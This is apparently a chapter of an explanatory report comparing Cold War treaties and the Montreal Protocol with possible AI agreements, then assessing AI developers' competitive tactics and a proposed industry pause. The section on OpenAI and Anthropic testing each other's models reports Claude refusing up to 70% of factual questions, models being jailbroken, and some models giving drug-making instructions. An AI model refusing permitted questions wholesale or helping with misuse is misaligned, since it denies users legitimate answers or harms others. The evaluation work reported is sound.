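The agreement covered only the high seas, and the worst later collisions happened closer to shore. On 12 February 1988 the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed within 12 nautical miles of Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The United States wanted to assert the right of innocent passage, under which a ship may cross another country's coastal waters if it does nothing to threaten that country. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships this passage only along certain routes, none of which were in the Black Sea.

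Soviet captains radioed that they had orders to strike the American ships *Caron* and *Yorktown*, and then steered into both. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reproduces the ships' messages, which report scraped paint on the *Caron* and minor hull damage and two unusable missiles on the *Yorktown*. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the collisions. A code of conduct for preventing accidents does little to prevent actions that a government has ordered.

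Both sides had a legal argument. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the ships were there partly to gather intelligence (*2 Soviet Vessels Bump U.S. Navy Warships in Black Sea*, 1988), and passage for that purpose isn't innocent under the United Nations convention on the law of the sea. But the two governments had different texts of the convention. The English text lets a coastal state restrict ships to certain routes where the safety of navigation requires it, while the Russian text could also allow restrictions for other reasons, such as national security.

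The dispute ended in a trade in September 1989. The Soviet Union accepted that warships could make innocent passage without permission, and the United States said in return that it had no reason to keep demonstrating that right in Soviet waters. According to Aceves, the State Department believed that the Soviet Union began to negotiate seriously only after the collisions. If so, the American challenge helped produce the settlement, though it could easily have ended in deaths.

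The U.S. and Russian navies continued to hold reviews long after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting that May, seven years after Russia seized Crimea. By then Russian pilots had made several dangerously close passes, including one within 50 feet of an American patrol plane in 2017.

Similar rules have been less successful between the United States and China, where confrontations have continued, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States mainly wants its crews to be safe in international waters, while China also wants to keep foreign forces out of the waters near its coast. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world, so the Soviet Union benefited from open seas too. Pedrozo adds that much of the Chinese harassment came from fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian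 agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't cover.

### Eradicating smallpox

The superpowers cooperated much more closely against smallpox, which killed about three in ten people who caught its severe form. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease worldwide. Both superpowers had already eliminated it at home but still had to guard against travelers bringing it back. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine.

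The campaign made slow progress until WHO expanded it in 1967. That year smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. WHO chose an American, Donald Henderson, to run the expanded program. Henderson later recalled that WHO's director-general expected it to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame.

The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, which stayed usable in hot countries without constant refrigeration. The United States paid for a campaign in 20 countries of western and central Africa, which were free of the disease by mid-1970. American scientists contributed a forked needle that let each vial vaccinate about four times as many people. Local health workers did most of the work and found they could stop outbreaks by tracing each patient's contacts and vaccinating the people around them.

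The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat on the campaign to eradicate smallpox. It cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, as much as the United States alone had been spending every two years to keep the virus out. But one country with hidden cases could reinfect the rest, and some governments did conceal outbreaks. WHO therefore sent independent commissions to search for cases, and waited at least two years after the last known case before declaring a country free of the disease.

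### The Biological Weapons Convention

While the Soviet Union was donating smallpox vaccine, its military was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, said the military's preferred strain came from India, where Soviet doctors had collected it in 1967 while helping to eradicate the disease. Historians have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but other evidence confirms that the program existed and was huge.

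In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. The first patient had been on a research ship that passed near an island where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. A retired Soviet general said thirty years later that a test had caused the outbreak, though some specialists still think the patient caught the virus on shore. The Soviet government never reported the outbreak to WHO.

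The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the naval agreement. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes, but they may keep them for peaceful ones, such as making vaccines.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. An early British draft would have let the United Nations investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons, but the final text left this out. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value. The United States therefore had almost nothing to lose by joining, even if other countries broke the treaty, which made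 it easier to accept a treaty without inspections.

In the early 1970s, by contrast, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but secretly researched biological weapons. The wider weapons program grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Ural Mountains, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials raised their suspicions in March 1980, just before their naval colleagues went to Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County*. The navies could compare photographs and ships' logs at their meeting, but nobody could make the Soviet Union open the laboratory for inspection.

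Proof took more than a decade to emerge. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped the victims' locations and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The treaty took effect in 1975, so the Soviet Union cheated for 17 years before its successor, Russia, admitted it. If each year counts as a round, with a 90% chance of another, that delay is well over the ten rounds that the agreement in the earlier example could survive. The round length and probability are only illustrative, but the delay was a real problem, because retaliation can't deter a government that doesn't expect anyone to prove what it has done.

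Eradication even made smallpox more valuable as a weapon. Countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone, so each year more people had no protection against it. Cooperation between rivals can therefore create an opportunity for one of them, particularly if it removes a defense both had used.

It is unclear whether inspections would have prevented the cheating. Treaty members negotiated a system of declarations and visits from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheaters and could expose commercial and defense secrets. That objection has some force, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before visitors arrive. Supporters replied that inspections can be useful without catching everything. The people running a program with tens of thousands of workers would have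 had to explain why many of its buildings were far too large for their supposed purpose.

### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could release chlorine in the upper atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

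The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed limits on them for years. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were dangerous, but argued that there was none. In 1986 it began supporting an international limit.

DuPont had several commercial reasons to support an international limit on CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and many companies sold them cheaply. The company could develop substitutes and sell them for more, but customers wouldn't switch while CFCs were available at the old price. It also faced a real chance that the United States would restrict CFCs by itself, which would leave the foreign market to European competitors. An international limit would apply to those competitors too.

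Scientific evidence still influenced DuPont. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month a large scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The public needed this change, even though DuPont had the money and skill to benefit from it.

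The American government also had an unusually strong reason to agree. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, doing so would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to the United States. These long-range estimates are rough, but the benefits exceed the cost by so much that even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. Cutting was the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, unlike cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

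Other countries had more reason to stay out and keep selling CFCs. The protocol therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country 3 units, and that being shut out of trade would cost it 10 if every other country joined and proportionally less if members made up less of the market. The country would then do better by joining once members made up more than 30% of the market. The protocol couldn't take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so by then a country with these costs would already have wanted to join.

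The trade rules would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. China and India would not join without help. The original protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to make the cuts. In 1990 members added a fund to pay the additional cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since paid several billion dollars into the fund.

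The Soviet Union also got a concession that let it finish CFC factories already in its five-year plan and count their output towards its allowance. In 1995 Russia said it couldn't meet the deadline for ending production. Other members could have cut off its trade, but they mostly paid it to close its factories, which it did by the end of 2000. This was a better response than strict retaliation, because Russia's main problem was a lack of money.

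### What happened to the chemicals

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Members met regularly and tightened the limits as substitutes improved, and they have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls. The concentration of CFC-11, one of the most important of these chemicals, fell slowly, from about 268 parts per trillion in the mid-1990s to about 225 in 2020, because the gas stays in the air for around fifty years. An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

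There was at least one large violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

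Air monitors let scientists detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol without entering a factory or asking anyone's permission, because producers could not hide CFCs that had already leaked into the air. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to detect cheating.

### Comparing ships, viruses and chemicals with software

Axelrod and Keohane's conditions fit these cases fairly well, with detection varying the most.

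| | Shared interest | Expected future dealings | Detecting and answering cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement** | Avoiding an accidental war | Constant encounters and yearly reviews | Immediate detection; protests or similar behavior in return |
| **Smallpox eradication** | Ending a disease that both paid to keep out | A campaign lasting more than a decade | Searches for hidden cases; little reason for the superpowers to cheat |
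| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Weak, since Soviet leaders wanted the weapons | As strong as for the naval agreement | Years of delay, and a Soviet veto |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Strong, especially once substitutes were available | Regular meetings that tightened the limits | Air monitoring, trade restrictions and payments |

The same two governments signed the naval agreement and the weapons treaty within weeks of each other, so general trust between them can't explain why one worked and the other didn't. The number of parties also mattered less than one might expect. The Montreal Protocol eventually included every country in the world, but only a limited number of companies made CFCs, so members could detect cheating by monitoring those companies and the air.

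An AI agreement could resemble any of these cases, depending on what the parties promised. If the United States and China agreed to report AI incidents to each other, the agreement would be most like the naval one, because both could keep building what they liked. Even if it succeeded, we would learn little about whether they could agree to limit their most capable models. Agreeing to such limits would be more like giving up a weapon, and a government might see a large advantage in secretly breaking them.

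Software is also harder to monitor than ships or gases. Two crews know immediately when their ships collide, but a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data center without releasing any chemical that could be detected across the border. The verification problem is closer to the one in biology, where the same equipment has both peaceful and hostile uses. Models are also easy to copy. Anyone who steals a model's weights can have a second working copy within hours, while a CFC smuggler still needs a factory to supply him.

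Training the most capable models requires very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. In that respect AI is more like CFCs, and an agreement might track the chips even if it couldn't track the software. But DuPont could give up CFCs because it had a substitute to sell. A developer that gave up a more capable model might have no safer product that did the same work, so it would lose more by agreeing.

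AI rivals may also disagree about how long their dealings will last. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI development, unlike the race to the moon, has no definite endpoint. Governments that believe this should expect many future chances to reward restraint and punish cheating. But a government that expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the rest has much less reason to worry about what its rival will do afterwards.

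## Which tactics among AI developers are fair, and which are not?

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers faced accusations of stealing trade secrets, copying models, inflating test scores and using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Courts have ruled on few of these disputes, and often only the companies involved know the facts. We can still ask whether a developer gained by improving its own product, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it endangered outsiders.

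### Prices, release dates and open weights

In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. Such a cut hurts rivals, but it is fair unless the company is selling below cost to drive them out. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a price is below cost, because developers rarely publish what it costs them to answer a question. Selling at a loss also doesn't prove that a company is trying to drive out rivals. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected.

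Releasing models faster is usually fair too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google model took first place in a popular ranking on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. But speed is an adversarial tactic if a developer gains it by skipping precautions that protect other people. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and was still thorough. If the shorter tests caught the same problems, the company had become more efficient.

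Some developers release open weights, so anyone can download and run their models. This can take customers from companies that charge for access, but it is hard to call the practice predatory pricing, because each additional download costs the developer almost nothing and outside programmers may improve the model.

The better objection concerns safety. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can't revoke access or update safeguards after releasing a model's weights. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, because no single company can control who uses them. Both sides are right about the facts, so whether a release is acceptable depends on the model. One more open model adds little danger if people can already download several that are just as capable, but if it is the first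 that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it by mistake couldn't be undone. A developer should therefore test a model more carefully before releasing its weights than before selling access to it.

### Hiring a rival's staff

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people got offers that large. Such offers are expensive for rivals but fair, since Meta wanted the researchers' work and the researchers could refuse. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

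Agreeing not to hire from each other would be worse. Apple, Google and several other technology companies settled after the US Justice Department accused them in 2010 of promising not to approach one another's employees, which kept those employees from getting better offers.

Hiring a rival's employees becomes theft when the new employer obtains or uses the old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Engineers can take their general skills to a new job, but not a copy of their old employer's source code.

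In a lawsuit filed in September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of crossing this line by hiring xAI employees to get xAI's code and its methods for running data centers. OpenAI denied this and called the case part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. One of the employees was Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI had already sued for allegedly taking files.

On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that she did not let it do so again. After that, xAI could only appeal.

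The ruling came before any trial, so it didn't establish what the departing employees took. The judge decided that xAI's allegations, even if true, would not make OpenAI responsible, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. This rule is sensible because if a company were liable whenever a recruit had copied files without its knowledge, hiring from competitors would be risky and employees would find it harder to change jobs.

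### Distillation without permission

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They disagree about whether distilling a competitor's model without permission is fair.

On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product. In a later letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much higher numbers.

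| Announced | Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Not given |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
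| September 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so we can't add them together. The numbers also don't measure how much each developer learned. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's own experiments, fewer exchanges were enough to produce significant gains. Anthropic also says it identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check this without its records.

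The American government supports the accusation. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they describe copying American models as the core of the six companies' strategy.

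The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba, also accused, had not answered questions in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In another Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The newspaper also complained that the American agencies had provided no evidence.

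The ministry accused the United States of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. But the comparison is weak if the model's owner gave permission. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that expressly allows distillation. An American company that trains on R1's answers therefore has DeepSeek's permission, while Anthropic forbids the same use of Claude.

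At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, apparently saw a difference too. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distilling its models when the article appeared in August. If the article is right, unauthorized distillation also harms developers that refuse to do it, because they fall behind competitors that copy.

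### Did the accusers do the same thing?

The most awkward reply to the February accusation, which Fortune (2026) raised the next day, is that Anthropic also learned from other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The objection has some merit, because developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of writing by people who never agreed to it, yet they forbid competitors to train on their models' output. A company that thinks training on published work is fair should at least explain why its own models' output is an exception.

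Anthropic has two reasonable answers. The first is that a distilled model can directly replace the model it learned from, whereas a chatbot that has learned from a novel usually doesn't replace the novel. Authors would dispute the point about novels, since people can use chatbots to produce competing books. The second is that the developers allegedly lied to get access. The judge in the authors' case also considered how the material was obtained, ruling that training on the books was lawful but building a library of pirated copies was not. By similar reasoning, learning from Claude's answers might be acceptable in itself, but using a false identity to get them would not be.

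Some of the alleged conduct would be wrong even if Anthropic had no right to stop distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers over ten days and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of similar conduct. The forwarded requests included passwords and confidential business documents. If this is true, the companies deceived their customers and exposed those customers' secrets to a foreign competitor.

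Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. This is plausible, because a model can learn Claude's programming skills from examples that never show Claude refusing a dangerous request. But a developer that distills Claude could add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on whether it does. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

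Unauthorized distillation through fraudulent accounts is an adversarial tactic. Even excellent work of its own doesn't excuse the copying company's deception. It is much harder to object to a developer that openly buys access to a competitor's model and studies the answers to find where its own model is worse.

### Cutting off a competitor

Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this use a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that it had been testing Claude, not training on it. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokesperson called the decision disappointing and said that OpenAI still let Anthropic use its models.

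Companies in the United States are generally free to refuse to deal with a competitor, and even a monopolist rarely has a duty to help one. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude was an ordinary commercial one. OpenAI could still build models, and Anthropic could restore access at any time. The decision would have been more worrying if it had kept OpenAI from checking Claude for dangers, but Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

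An earlier case did more harm to bystanders. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most access to Claude from Windsurf, a small company that made programming software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company got less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save its limited computing power for long-term customers.

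Anthropic had a legitimate reason not to supply a company that OpenAI planned to buy, but the sale hadn't happened when Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, and some of the harm fell on programmers who relied on Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several of its researchers, another start-up bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored access. Longer notice would have protected Anthropic's interests almost as well and done less harm to Windsurf's customers.

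### Choosing the best score

Developers also compete for places in public rankings, which influence customers and investors. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

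Singh and colleagues studied 2 million of these contests and found that the Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Every score includes some luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 15 for 10 versions and about 6 for two. A company can therefore appear to improve its model just by entering more versions of it.

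Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that error.

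LMArena's other objections are stronger. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would shrink as new users voted on the published model. For example, if a score based on 3,000 votes is 20 points too high, another 9,000 votes would cut the error to about 5 points, because the early votes would then be a quarter of the total. LMArena also pointed out that the researchers had chosen how much luck to include in their simulation. Singh and colleagues also report the simulation's result inconsistently, giving the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

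The bigger concern may be that companies can train for the ranking itself. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little at other tasks. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model marks the answers, so the result might not apply to human voters. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which gave them far more opportunity than smaller developers to train this way.

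Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked much lower. Meta had labeled the tested version as experimental, but the score could still mislead people because many readers would have assumed it belonged to the model they were getting.

Testing 27 versions and releasing the best is normal product development. It becomes deceptive when a company publicizes the best score and hides the other 26. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. That policy makes the practice fairer to rivals, but it doesn't make the published score more informative for customers. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the incentive to pick the best result.

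Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The researchers recommended publishing every score and limiting private versions, for instance to three at a time. LMArena promised a milder measure. If a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. The new votes will remove most of the luck from the score, but customers still won't know how the other versions did.

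### Safety warnings and political money

Developers also try to win by influencing the law. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Each side can claim to be defending the public but would also benefit if its candidates won.

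David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from competition. Axios reports that critics make the same charge about demands for more scrutiny of open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

A developer's sincerity in supporting a rule is easier to judge if we look at whom the rule would burden. Anthropic endorsed a 2025 California law that requires developers to publish their safety practices. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic but not most start-ups, so the law is a poor tool for keeping start-ups out. Anthropic's support for a ban on releasing the weights of capable models would be more suspicious, since the ban would barely affect Anthropic and could destroy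 some competitors' businesses.

That still wouldn't make the ban wrong, but legislators should ask for evidence that open models are dangerous, preferably from researchers who don't work for a closed developer. Political spending is fair in the sense that each side would have to accept it from the other. It becomes an adversarial tactic if a company misleads voters or officials by exaggerating or hiding the danger.

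### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense just after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military, but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. On 26 February, Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

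The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI would provide its models for the military's classified networks.

Taking a contract that a rival has turned down is ordinary competition. It would be worse if OpenAI won the contract by accepting a danger to the public that Anthropic had refused. When every capable supplier insists on the same limit, the buyer has to accept it or go without. But if one supplier drops it, the others lose the business and the limit protects nobody. Developers face the same prisoner's dilemma over safety tests.

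OpenAI said that it had not given way. It said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, and that its engineers and technical safeguards would help enforce those limits. Altman also opposed the label for Anthropic and asked the department to offer all developers the same terms. Critics replied that the agreement allowed all lawful purposes and mostly referred to existing law, which lets the government buy large amounts of personal data about Americans from commercial sellers. Amodei called much of OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he later apologized for the tone.

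A few days after the announcement, Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department then added an explicit ban on using the models for domestic surveillance, including surveillance based on purchased data.

The amendment suggests the first version was weaker than Anthropic's limit on surveillance, so OpenAI undercut that limit, at least briefly. It also suggests public criticism can partly repair such a limit. We know less about the limit on weapons, because the companies have published only parts of the contract and outsiders can't watch how the military uses the models. OpenAI's motives were probably mixed, since it could reasonably think some safeguards were better than leaving the work to a supplier with none.

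The government's conduct was more clearly coercive than OpenAI's. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but the government also tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and later that month Judge Lin, who also heard the xAI case, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while a separate challenge was pending.

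### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models on 27 August 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Engadget noted the timing in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. For the tests, each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

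The tests revealed weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, though in one test the gap with o3 disappeared after the researchers accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

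In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 wrong, and another answers 90 and gets 45 wrong. The second gives three times as many correct answers, but also three times as many false ones.

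Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found none that seemed seriously misaligned, meaning none consistently pursued aims its developers didn't intend. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

Competitors can be useful inspectors because they have the skill to find problems in each other's models and little reason to hide them. They also have a reason to exaggerate, but this is less of a worry when both sides publish at the same time and can answer unfair results. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the two companies, since each knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult. OpenAI also found that Anthropic's tests covered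 some behavior OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

The exercise covered only models already on sale. It could help the companies improve the next model, but it couldn't stop the release of a dangerous one.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a more permanent channel. Its members compete to build the most useful model, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on the others', so a warning from one company can protect all their users.

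The joint effort against distillation, which Bloomberg reported citing unnamed sources, is a different kind of cooperation because it protects the members' businesses against outside competitors. It can still be fair. Banks warn one another about fraud, and a developer that has caught someone using a false identity can reasonably warn other developers.

The danger is that the companies could start deciding together whom to serve. If Anthropic learns from OpenAI that an account is fraudulent and closes it, Anthropic is enforcing its own rules. But if the companies agreed to refuse service to an honest start-up because it might become a competitor, they would be organizing a boycott, which antitrust law may forbid. They can reduce this danger by sharing only evidence of fraud or attacks and letting each company decide how to respond.

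The Forum is much weaker than the nuclear operators' institute, INPO. It doesn't inspect its members or rate their safety, and a company that ignored a warning wouldn't risk losing its insurance. Its warnings also go mainly to its members, although a jailbreak that works on Claude might work just as well on a Chinese model that millions of people use.

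## Can AI developers lawfully agree to slow down?

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. A developer may lawfully slow down on its own, but an agreement among developers to slow down could break American antitrust law, even if they all wanted to prevent a disaster.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement, where an AI can design and build its own successor without human help. The company wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already speeding up AI research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that everyone could verify it.

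Anthropic reasoned, much as it had in February when it dropped its own pledge, that a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already asked all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

Anthropic thought that a credible pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes.

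In July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed appeal in a 12 September essay calling for a deliberate slowdown across the industry. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Amodei wrote that the government needn't take part in the developers' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

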